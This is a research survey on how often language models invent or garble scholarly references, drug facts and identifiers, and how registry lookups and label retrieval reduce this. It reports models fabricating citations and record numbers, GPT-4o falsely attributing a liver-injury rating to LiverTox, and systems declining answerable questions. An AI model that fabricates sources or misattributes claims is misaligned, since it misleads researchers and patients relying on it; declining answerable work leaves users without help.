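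A working identifier doesn't prove that a reference is right. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe a model that gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. This error is similar to the one in *Petersen v. Iran Air*, and a program can catch it the same way, by comparing the title in the PubMed record with the title in the reference.

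When a reference has no identifier, a program has to search by title and apply a rule for whether the closest result counts as a match. The choice of rule has a large effect on published fabrication rates.

### Invented references in published papers

Automated matching always rejects some real references, so a count of unmatched references overstates the number of fakes. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring how the unmatched share has changed since ChatGPT appeared. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

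Their software searched for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1 percent. A language model then removed items that were not academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. They then searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

The share of references that remained after these steps was roughly flat until late 2022, then rose, fastest from mid-2024. The researchers treat the earlier level as ordinary error and count only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

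This method can't identify which references are fake, and it assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched share. That assumption is plausible because the excess is larger in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing. The total is more likely to be too low than too high, because a real title with invented authors counts as a match, as does a fake title that several papers have already cited.

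Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. An editor who looks for obviously bogus papers will therefore miss most of the affected papers.

### References that models write from memory

In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports a much larger test, which asked ten models for references in four fields without letting them search. Software looked up the 69,557 citations in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored each match out of 100, mostly on the title. Naser counted any citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated, which gave rates from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8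 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

But 58.3 percent of the "hallucinated" citations scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations in that range, 71 turned out to be real papers. Counting the whole range as real cuts the overall rate from 42 percent to 17 percent, and Haiku's from 56.8 percent to 22.8 percent. The lower figures are better estimates of how often these models invent papers, because the higher ones include many real papers with garbled details.

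Topaz and colleagues set a harder task. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it, again without web search. In 55.4 percent of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. The rate was 35.3 percent for the five models released in 2026. Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, because 50 of the 69 passages had contained a fabricated reference when published, and there may be no real paper that fits such a passage.

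Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 percent, but it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3 percent of its references. Of the other models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined with any frequency.

Models also made many mistakes about real papers. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal and year were right more than 95 percent of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7 percent of the time. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the others. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every field right in 54.6 percent of its responses.

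Instructions in the prompt can raise the fabrication rate. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, put 144 questions to four older models under five sets of instructions and checked the 17,443 citations against Crossref and Semantic Scholar. Limiting the references to a range of years, typically the latest five, cut the share of verified citations from 38.1 to 11.9 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5 to 1.9 percent for GPT-4o, even though almost all of the citations carried a year within the range. Naser found a milder effect, with all ten models doing worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work.

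Other instructions had smaller or mixed effects. Asking for a survey of the literature raised Claude Sonnet's verifiable share to 47.5 percent but lowered it from 9 to 2 percent for Qwen 2.5-14B, a small open model. Telling models not to claim access to memorised training documents made little difference. With all three rules together, GPT-4o's verifiable share fell to 0.5 percent.

The absolute shares are rough, because software could neither confirm nor reject about half of the citations. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found 16 fabricated, 4 real and 15 still unclear. Every prompt also required five or eight references, so the models had little opportunity to leave out doubtful ones. A more useful rule to test would be "leave out any reference you are unsure of".

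In all three experiments, the models generated references without access to a registry. The researchers used registries only to check the answers, so the results show how often models invent references but not how much a lookup would help.

### Revising references against registry records

Topaz and colleagues suggest that a database should supply the full record, so the model has nothing to fill in. Rao and Callison-Burch came close to testing this. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for references to 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The references had to be in BibTeX, a format with a separate field for each detail. The prompt gave each paper's title and first author, and all three models could search the web. The researchers scored nine fields: entry type, author, title, year, venue, volume, issue number, pages and DOI.

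With web search alone, 83.6 percent of fields were correct, but only 50.9 percent of entries had every field correct. Omissions were the most common error, at 10.1 percent of fields, and the models fabricated only 1.8 percent.

The researchers then added clibib, a small program that sends an identifier or title to the Zotero Translation Server. This open software fetches records from Crossref, PubMed, the computer science bibliography DBLP and other sources. A DOI returns exactly one record, and the lookup doesn't use a language model.

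Researchers tested clibib, a tool that fetches bibliographic records, in two ways. In the one-stage version, the model had both clibib and web search, and had to find the paper's DOI or web address, call clibib and write the entry in one process. In the two-stage version, the model drafted the entry, ordinary code fetched the record, and the model then revised its draft. Google's software did not allow the one-stage version for Gemini.

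| Model | Fields correct, web search only | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |
| All three | 83.6% | not available | 91.5% |

The two-stage gain across all three models was 8.0 points before rounding, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent.

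One of Gemini's drafts shows how the revision works. It was for "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks", which Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2012. Gemini got the title, authors, year and venue right but gave the pages as 539–547. The paper is on pages 548–556, so Gemini had the right length and the wrong starting point. The two-stage process would treat this draft as follows:

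1. Code looks up the paper by its web address or, failing that, its DOI or title.
2. The code compares the expected title with the title in the record, dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words in both. Identical titles score 1. If the score is below 0.3, the process stops and the draft stands.
3. The model receives its draft and the record, with instructions to compare the titles again. If they match, it replaces its own details with those in the record.
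4. If the record lacks a field, the model keeps its own value.

If the record includes the page numbers, 539–547 becomes 548–556. If it doesn't, the wrong pages stay.

The process fully corrected only 14.3 percent of drafts that described the wrong paper, compared with 57.9 percent of drafts with just one or two faulty fields. When asked about a 2016 study of urinary tract cancer, GPT-5 described a different study by the same first author from the same year. The titles don't match, so the model is instructed to leave its draft unchanged.

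#### Why two stages worked better

The one-stage version spoiled 4.8 percent of correct fields, and the two-stage version spoiled 0.8 percent. These overall rates cover different sets of models, but the rate also fell for both models tested with each version, from 4.3 to 1.0 percent for GPT-5 and from 5.3 to 0.4 percent for Claude. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that a model does worse when it has to search, choose a result, call a tool and write the entry at once. Even after finding the right paper, it may fill in the details from memory. In the second stage, it only has to compare two short entries.

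In an experiment by Szeider, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced perfect entries for 28.2 percent of computer science papers with web search alone. When software exported the DBLP record directly, 82.7 percent were perfect. When the model read the record and retyped it, it left out the DOI, volume and pages 36.5 percent of the time, so it is best to let software do the copying.

The comparison also favours the two-stage method because, according to the published algorithm, its lookup starts from the paper's metadata, apparently taken from the benchmark, while the one-stage model had to find an identifier itself. A real user often has only a title and an author. The lookup would then depend on a title search, which Rao and Callison-Burch call unreliable, so the two-stage results are probably somewhat better than everyday users would get.

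The researchers built much of their answer key with clibib, so a copied clibib record could be marked correct simply because it matched the key. They found larger gains in the three subjects where they had also consulted DBLP or PubMed, which is reassuring. But DBLP had matched only 22 of 250 quantum computing papers, so much of that subset had no independent check. Some of the improvement also came from tidier formatting. Almost 14 percent of the titles were only partly correct, mostly because of small formatting differences, even though the prompt had supplied the title.

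Every prompt named a real paper, so the experiment tests correction of a paper's details and can't show whether a registry stops a model from inventing papers. The results for individual fields are only mildly encouraging on that point. The one-stage version corrected 49.2 percent of missing fields but only 18.1 percent of fabricated ones. The two-stage version did better on fabricated fields, by 22 points for GPT-5 and 32 for Claude.

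The evidence does not include an experiment comparing how many nonexistent papers the same model cites on a topic with and without registry access. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2024 comparison in which ordinary chatbots got the worst possible hallucination score and literature-search tools such as Elicit scored near zero. The difference is large, but these are different products, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it is due to registry access.

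#### Why recent papers were harder

With web search alone, the share of correct fields fell 27.7 points, from 92.7 percent for popular papers to 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. It was 82.0 percent for rarely cited papers. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2 to 41.4 percent.

Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the fall to reliance on memory. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 entries, 48 of them for popular papers, and still got 85.1 percent of their fields right. The models searched for nearly all the recent papers, so a failure to search doesn't explain the gap.

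But memory can't be the whole explanation. On AI papers, GPT-5 scored 59.7 percent for 2025 and 34.6 percent for 2026, although all of these papers came out after its training data ended. The score was probably lower for 2026 because search engines had not yet indexed many of the newest papers. Search quality also matters, since Gemini's accuracy fell by only 9.7 points from popular to recent papers, while Claude's fell by 38.7.

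Registries also lag behind new publications, which are the papers a model is least likely to know. Clibib found no record in 14.7 percent of lookups for recent papers, compared with 10.6 percent for popular ones. In the one-stage test, it raised accuracy on recent papers by only 4.5 points, to 60.4 percent.

### Links in deep research reports

Many people now get references from deep research agents, which run a series of searches and write a long report with links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from two of these agents and from eight models that used ordinary web search. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of saved web pages, had no copy of it. Some of those links may once have worked, because a page can disappear before anyone archives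 it.

Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links were dead and 3 to 13 percent were invented. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates of both. It gave 113 links per question, of which 13.3 percent were invented. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question, of which 3.5 percent were invented. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links had once led to real pages, which suggests it found them in an outdated search index. Every dead link from four OpenAI models with ordinary search was invented.

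The researchers then gave three models a tool that tests a link and looks for an archived copy. Dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, mostly because websites blocked it. A check with a real browser suggested about nine in ten of those links were fine.

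This is the clearest evidence that a lookup reduces invention rather than just correcting details. Part of the gain may come from citing less, since GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question in the main test and 11 with the tool. The tool also requires a capable model. The smaller GPT-5-nano used it but kept returning links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds. Even a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

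### Finding false references in finished papers

Editors and reviewers instead have to find the fakes in a finished reference list. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well software detects them, using a benchmark of 2,526 BibTeX entries, some real and some with one of 14 kinds of error. The errors include DOIs that don't exist, real authors with an invented title, and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The researchers made most of the false entries by altering real ones.

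The table shows results for some checkers on 1,119 of the entries. The last column is calculated from the other two using Bayes' rule, assuming that 2 percent of references are false, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no tools | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
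| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no tools | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, no tools | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

In a list of 10,000 references with 200 fakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch 183 of the fakes but also flag 1,578 real references. Someone would then have to check every flagged reference.

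With database lookups, GPT-5.1 caught more fake references but also flagged more real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. If three databases each lacked 10 percent of real papers and their gaps were unrelated, flagging every reference missing from at least one database would wrongly flag 27 percent of real papers. Flagging only references missing from all three would wrongly flag 0.1 percent. Real gaps overlap, so the second figure would be higher in practice, but the second rule would still produce far fewer false alarms.

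The last row of the table shows the best results by far. In this procedure, a rule-based program called bibtex-updater marks each entry as verified, false or uncertain, and only the uncertain ones go to the language model, which can make up to five lookups. But the researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and describe its scores as an upper limit.

False alarms are also more common for new papers. GPT-5.1 without tools wrongly flagged 41.1 percent of real references in the main set and 75.9 percent of those from 2024 and 2025. It seems to flag any paper it doesn't recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did much better on these recent papers, perhaps because their newer training data included them.

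The 2 percent assumption may be too high. If the rate were 0.39 percent, as the Cornell-led audit estimated for arXiv, only about one in ten of the best checker's flags would be correct. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the audit counted only titles that don't exist, while HALLMARK also counts real papers with wrong details. Kim and colleagues show that excluding such papers changes which checker ranks first, and conferences have not agreed on what counts as an invented reference.

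A manual search of computing education papers points to the same conclusion. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 464 suspicious references, of which the researchers could confirm 30 (6 percent) as hallucinated. They were deliberately cautious, so some of the others may also be fake.

In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a checker on 100 fake, AI-generated citations that the company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The checker finds the closest paper in Semantic Scholar and compares the title, authors and journal. It rated 66 of the fakes as probably hallucinated, 28 as a partial match and 6 as verified. Neralla and colleagues count the partial matches as catches, which gives a detection rate of 94 percent. But the test included no real references, so it doesn't show how many of those would also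 be rated as partial matches.

Author names revealed most of the fakes, because the titles often resembled real ones. Author names are therefore a good warning sign but not proof that a paper is invented, since models also add invented co-authors to real papers. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five other checkers and found them useful for early warnings but limited by gaps in the databases, incomplete records and errors in reading reference lists.

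### What conferences, journals and preprint servers do

GPTZero found invented references in 53 of 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers, even though each had passed review by three to five people. At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, *Testing Our Foundations* reports 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026. In biomedicine, an earlier audit by Topaz and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in about 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

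ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without further review. It also reported that the checker had a significant false-positive rate, as expected from the HALLMARK results. ACL, the main conference on language processing, published a statement in 2026 on rejecting such papers.

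arXiv moderators don't systematically check references, but they reject a disproportionate share of papers with fake ones, probably because those papers have other faults. Zhao and colleagues at Cornell estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent citations still get through. Journals do no better. The same researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3 percent of those references remained.

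Authors are better placed than editors to run these checks. In a paper with 50 real references, the best HALLMARK checker would raise about two false alarms, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own would raise about eight. An author who has read the papers can clear two false alarms in minutes by supplying links. An editor with thousands of submissions can't do this for each one, and an editor who mistakes a false alarm for a real problem ends up accusing someone of fabrication. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend treating a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference, never as proof that it was invented.

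## Do official drug records reduce false statements about medicines?

Unlike invented references, most false statements about medicines concern real drugs. They give the wrong dose, an unapproved use, or an interaction nobody has found. Checking that the drug exists would catch almost none of these errors, so the software has to compare each claim with the drug's official record.

### Where the official records are

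In the United States, a drug's official record is its label. For a prescription drug, the label is several pages of prescribing information, not the sticker on the bottle. It lists the approved uses, doses, side effects and conditions that rule the drug out (contraindications). The manufacturer writes the label, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it along with the drug. Many over-the-counter products follow standard FDA rules and don't need individual approval. In China, the national regulator approves the equivalent document, the package insert.

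Three public databases supply most of the records in the experiments below. DailyMed, a site run by the National Library of Medicine, publishes drug labels as companies submit them to the FDA, including labels for some products the FDA has not approved, such as homeopathic remedies. Software can search the labels through openFDA, the FDA's programming interface. openFDA also offers FAERS, a collection of reports of suspected side effects. These reports do not establish that a drug caused the harm.

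LiverTox, from the National Institutes of Health, contains expert summaries of the evidence on liver injury for more than 1,300 drugs. It rates most of these drugs from A, a well-known cause of liver injury, to E, an unlikely cause.

### Prescription review in Shanghai

The most direct test of package inserts used the Shanghai prescription checker, which copies parts of an insert into the prompt when the drug codes match. Liu and colleagues ran it on 213 outpatient prescriptions from one teaching hospital, using Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The model ran on the hospital's own server, so patient data stayed in the hospital.

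The model checked all the doctors' prescriptions twice, once without the inserts and once with them. Two senior pharmacists then judged its warnings, and a third settled disagreements. The pharmacists counted a warning as a hallucination if it contradicted the insert or established clinical guidance.

The drop from 42 prescriptions with a false statement to 10 is a fall from 19.7 to 4.7 percent. The paired results were:

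| | False statement with inserts | No false statement with inserts |
|---|---|---|
| False statement from memory | 9 | 33 |
| No false statement from memory | 1 | 170 |

The inserts removed the problem on 33 prescriptions and introduced it on one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The model gave 101 warnings from memory and 94 with the inserts, while the share that were false fell from 42 to 11 percent, so it didn't improve simply by giving fewer warnings.

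The inserts reduced errors about dosing and indications (approved uses) much more than errors about drug interactions. Without them, the model gave wrong dosing advice 19 times, made up interactions 16 times and stated false indications 7 times. With the inserts, interaction errors halved to 8, while the other two types fell from a combined 26 to 2.

This is probably because an insert describes one drug and an interaction involves two. The insert gives the correct dose, so the model only has to copy it. But 583 drugs can form 169,653 pairs, and the knowledge base has no entries for pairs. Inserts also often warn about a whole class of drugs, such as those that slow a particular liver enzyme, and the model must work out whether the other drug belongs to that class. Most of the remaining interaction errors were on prescriptions with more than two drugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model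 extrapolates beyond the inserts when information about several drugs overlaps.

Other models also report interactions too readily. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026), a review of 83 studies, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often reported interactions that were missing from the reference list. None of the 213 prescriptions in the Shanghai sample contained a clinically significant interaction, so the sample can't show whether the checker would catch a real one.

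The sample also favoured the method, because the 583 inserts cover only part of the hospital's drug list but happened to include every drug in the test. The pharmacists judged the model partly against the same inserts it had been given, so a model that faithfully copied an outdated insert would still score well. They also judged only explicit warnings, so they did not count any false reason the model gave for approving a prescription.

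### Finding the right passage

Unlike a prescription, a doctor's question usually doesn't include a drug code, so the software has to search. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026), in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, built such a search for LiverTox. They split its drug files into 8,759 passages. When a question names a drug, the software searches only that drug's file and gives the model the five best passages.

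Four models answered 25 questions this way. GPT-4o also answered them without retrieval, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to use only LiverTox. Three liver specialists rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which system wrote them.

GPT-4o scored 4.58 for accuracy with retrieval and 3.64 without it. The specialists found no hallucinations in the 100 answers that used retrieval and several in the 50 that didn't. Telling GPT-4o to use LiverTox without giving it access did not help. It scored 3.24, which is not significantly different from 3.64. LiverTox gives the epilepsy drug phenytoin an A. GPT-4o gave it a D with the ordinary prompt and, when told to use LiverTox, gave it a C that it falsely attributed to "the LiverTox database".

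This test is more circular than the Shanghai one, because the researchers counted any statement missing from LiverTox as a hallucination. They included GPT-4o's statement that long-term use of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin may lead to cirrhosis, although doctors have published such cases. The wrong phenytoin ratings are errors by any standard, but some of the gap reflects only agreement with LiverTox. The questions also covered well-documented drugs under their generic names, which makes retrieval easier.

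Models answer less accurately from a full drug label than from the relevant passage alone. In *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA reviewers to write 17,223 questions about 700 prescription labels, which they call the legally authoritative documents on these drugs. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. On questions about a single fact, the models scored an average of 22 percent from memory, 53 percent with the whole label and about 79 percent with only the passage that contained the answer.

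The whole label always included that passage, so the models lost about 26 points by having to find it. Accuracy was lower on longer labels. Some of the shortfall may come from the grading. Another model compared each answer with a reference answer based on a narrow passage, and it may have marked down correct answers that were fuller than the reference.

Xiong and colleagues also asked 3,935 questions about information that was not on the label. Most models declined nearly all of them, but Claude Opus answered 22.6 percent. The models declined between 11 and 21 percent of the single-fact questions whose answers were on the label.

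Retrieval can make answers worse. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a comparison by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues, who asked three models about antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. Retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models and left the third's about the same.

### DrugClaw and DrugAudit

An agent with access to many databases must choose both the right database and the right passage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, describe such an agent and a benchmark for testing it. DrugClaw runs on GPT-5-mini and draws on a registry of 57 drug data sources, including openFDA. One version searches a subset of these sources once. The other can search twice, links the records it finds, and searches the web if those records are insufficient.

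DrugAudit has 3,772 questions, each written by Claude Opus 4.7 from a record in one of eight databases. One question is how many FAERS reports of nausea there are for the heart drug atenolol, and the answer is 7,618.

The benchmark scores the answer and its citations separately. Two other models judge whether the answer is right (1 point), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0). Each citation then gets a weight:

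- 1.0 for regulators' records and peer-reviewed sources, such as FDA labels, FAERS and PubMed.
- 0.7 for curated databases such as DrugBank.
- 0.5 for aggregators, which compile information from elsewhere.

An answer that cites an FDA label and one aggregator therefore gets a source score of 0.75. The idea is that a reader can check the regulator's record directly, while an aggregator's copy may be wrong or out of date.

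The weights describe where a record comes from, not how good the evidence is. A FAERS count of unverified reports gets 1.0, while LiverTox, which contains expert-reviewed evidence, gets 0.5 because it counts as an aggregator. The score also depends on which source an answer names, whether or not the system opened it, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.82 without any tools.

| System | Answer score | Answer score, unreadable verdicts counted as wrong | Source score |
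|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no tools | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5, no tools | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| ToolUniverse | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Biomni | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| DeepEvidence | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| DrugClaw, single pass | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| DrugClaw, repeated search | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.92 |

ToolUniverse, Biomni and DeepEvidence are other research agents, also running on GPT-5-mini. DrugClaw beats all of them in the first column. But the main judge returned no readable verdict on about 30 percent of the single-pass answers and 47 percent of the repeated-search answers, and Wang and colleagues left those answers out. The middle column, calculated from their overall scores, counts them as wrong. The single-pass version then only ties DeepEvidence, and the repeated-search version falls below GPT-5 with no tools. Some of those answers were surely right, so the true scores lie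 between the two columns.

DrugClaw did best on the 917 questions for which the database has no data. It scored 0.97 on those with readable verdicts, compared with 0.67 for DeepEvidence and 0.48 for GPT-5. One of these questions was what ChEMBL, a database of drug activity, reports about the heart drug amiodarone and a protein called EGFR. ChEMBL has no such record, and DrugClaw answered that it didn't know. Biomni gave a precise measurement and a record number that doesn't exist.

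But that caution also led the single-pass version to decline questions that did have an answer. It declined about 1,550 questions, and at least 600 of those must have been answerable. Wang and colleagues report that 91 percent of its refusals were correct, but that figure covers only refusals with readable verdicts.

The benchmark's design also favours DrugClaw. Its questions come from databases that DrugClaw can query, and the researchers fetched the records with the same tools DrugClaw uses, while the other agents had to find their own way to those records. On the atenolol question, DrugClaw answered 7,619, which was off by one because the count had changed. Biomni found no reports, and DeepEvidence gave the total for all drugs, about 5 million. This shows that access to a registry is of little use if the query is wrong, but not how DrugClaw would do on questions that someone else wrote.

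On drug questions from a US medical licensing exam, the repeated-search version scored 92.0 percent, the next-best agents 90.2 percent and GPT-5 without tools 89.8 percent. These differences are within the margin of error. The exam tests general medical knowledge more than the ability to look up facts, so a registry is unlikely to help much.

### Models know uses better than contraindications

People often ask a chatbot about a medicine without giving it any records, so the answer depends on what the model learned in training. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) examined how often ordinary text names the diseases a drug treats and the conditions that make it dangerous, called contraindications. The study sampled three uses and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs from a medical database. It compared each drug's uses with that same drug's contraindications, so famous drugs with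 long articles can't distort the result.

| Source | Uses named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Whole FDA label (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% |

All the percentages are low partly because the database lists very specific diseases, while the texts often name a broader condition. The difference between the columns is more informative. Wikipedia and PubMed mention uses about twice as often as contraindications, while FDA labels mention both about equally often.

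The models showed a similar gap. Rayeed and colleagues tested five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on five-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 20 percent. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on uses rose from 31.5 to 49.8 percent, but accuracy on contraindications rose only from 22.2 to 27.2 percent. A person who asks such a model about a drug is therefore more likely to get a correct answer about what it treats than about who should avoid it.

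The largest of these models has only 14 billion parameters, and much bigger models may recall more contraindications. The researchers also couldn't see the training text, so they could show only a correlation between the two gaps. The link is still plausible, because the models used a written contraindication just as well as a written use. When a retrieved passage named the right condition, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on uses.

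Replacing a passage from Wikipedia or PubMed with one from the FDA label improved accuracy on contraindication questions only when the label named the condition. Accuracy rose from 40.0 to 55.8 percent on those 135 questions but fell by 4.9 points on the other 211, a net gain of about 3 points across all 346.

The software also has to search the whole label. Only 2.6 percent of the sampled contraindications appeared in the section headed "Contraindications", and most of the others were listed as warnings in other sections. For example, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin can dangerously worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The US label puts this in the boxed warning at the top, so a program that reads only the contraindications section would miss it.

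### Does agreeing with the label make advice safer?

Most of these experiments count a statement as false when it contradicts a record. Fewer such statements should mean safer advice if the record is right, covers the question and fits the patient, but any of these conditions can fail.

Drug labels can lag behind the evidence. In September 2023, an FDA advisory committee concluded unanimously that oral phenylephrine, a common ingredient in cold tablets, does not relieve a blocked nose. The FDA did not propose removing it from the list of permitted decongestants until November 2024. In the meantime, a model that repeated the label would have matched the official record while recommending a drug that doesn't work.

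A drug label can be out of date and still be the better source on safety, because the alternatives may be updated even more slowly. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 study which found that more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles had not been updated a year after an FDA safety warning.

Labels also leave out most off-label uses, for which doctors prescribe a drug without formal approval. The US label for amitriptyline lists only depression, but guidelines recommend the drug for nerve pain. A checker that relies on labels can't distinguish a well-supported off-label prescription from a mistake. This matters for the Shanghai system because 51 of the 67 errors in its sample were inappropriate indications. The richer references that the team decided against would help.

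Even the correct dose can depend on the product. The general daily maximum for acetaminophen (paracetamol) is 4,000 mg, but the US label for Extra Strength Tylenol sets a limit of 3,000 mg, so the model needs information about which product the person is taking.

A model also has to apply the rule correctly. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 everyday questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen and judged the answers against DailyMed labels. Without the labels, the models approved between 14.0 and 60.5 percent of prohibited doses. GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day because the total stays within 4,000 mg, although the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg.

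Giving the models the label's dosing facts raised their accuracy but could also make them overlook missing information. If someone asks whether they can take another tablet without saying when they took the last one, the safe response is to ask, because the label gives only the required interval between doses, not the time that has passed. Similarly, the Shanghai checker could not judge whether a dose suited a patient's kidneys because it had no access to test results, allergies or earlier prescriptions.

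The other half of the Shanghai study provides the closest evidence on safety. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions with and without the checker. Experts had judged 62 of them inappropriate. The pharmacists caught 34 of these on their own and 61 with the checker, which also let them work about twice as fast. They dismissed 10 of its 15 false alarms. However, the review took place after the prescriptions had been written, and nobody measured harm to patients.

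The pharmacists never worked with a version of the checker that lacked the inserts, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the official records. More experienced pharmacists might also gain less. The checker would be less useful where errors are rarer. In this sample, 29 percent of prescriptions were inappropriate, and about 80 percent of the checker's flags were correct. Liu and colleagues estimate that only about 35 percent of flags would be correct if 5 percent of prescriptions were inappropriate.

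## Do code and chemical registries stop models inventing identifiers?

Hospitals and laboratories often store a code instead of a word. A model that writes the wrong code can put a different disease into a patient's record, and few readers will notice, because hardly anyone knows the codes by heart. Unlike the drug-label experiments, which tested statements about medicines, the experiments below test whether a model can produce the right identifier or use one.

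| Name | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | A vocabulary of clinical terms for patient records | 233604007 (pneumonia) |
| ICD-10 | The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, used for statistics and billing | C34 (cancer of the bronchus or lung) |
| Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) | A list of over 18,000 abnormalities seen in patients, used mainly for rare diseases | HP:0001337 (tremor) |
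| PubChem | The US government's free database of chemicals | 2244 (aspirin) |
| ChEMBL | A free European database of drug-like molecules and their measured effects | CHEMBL25 (aspirin) |
| CAS number | The number that CAS assigns to a substance | 50-78-2 (aspirin) |
| SMILES | A way of writing a molecule's structure as a line of text | CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O (aspirin) |

### Arbitrary codes and strings that carry meaning

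Aspirin's CAS number, 50-78-2, can't be worked out from the molecule, so a person or a model has to memorise it or look it up. A SMILES string spells out the atoms and how they connect, so a chemist can write it from a drawing of the molecule and a program can calculate the formula from it. ICD-10 codes are partly descriptive. Codes for cancers start with C and the digits narrow down the site, so a model can often work out the beginning of the code from the diagnosis.

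A Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) number that is missing from the HPO does not refer to anything. An invented software package name is more dangerous, because an attacker can register it. But a SMILES string that is missing from PubChem may describe a valid molecule that nobody has registered. Software can test whether the structure is chemically possible without a registry, and needs a lookup only to find out which known substance, if any, the string describes.

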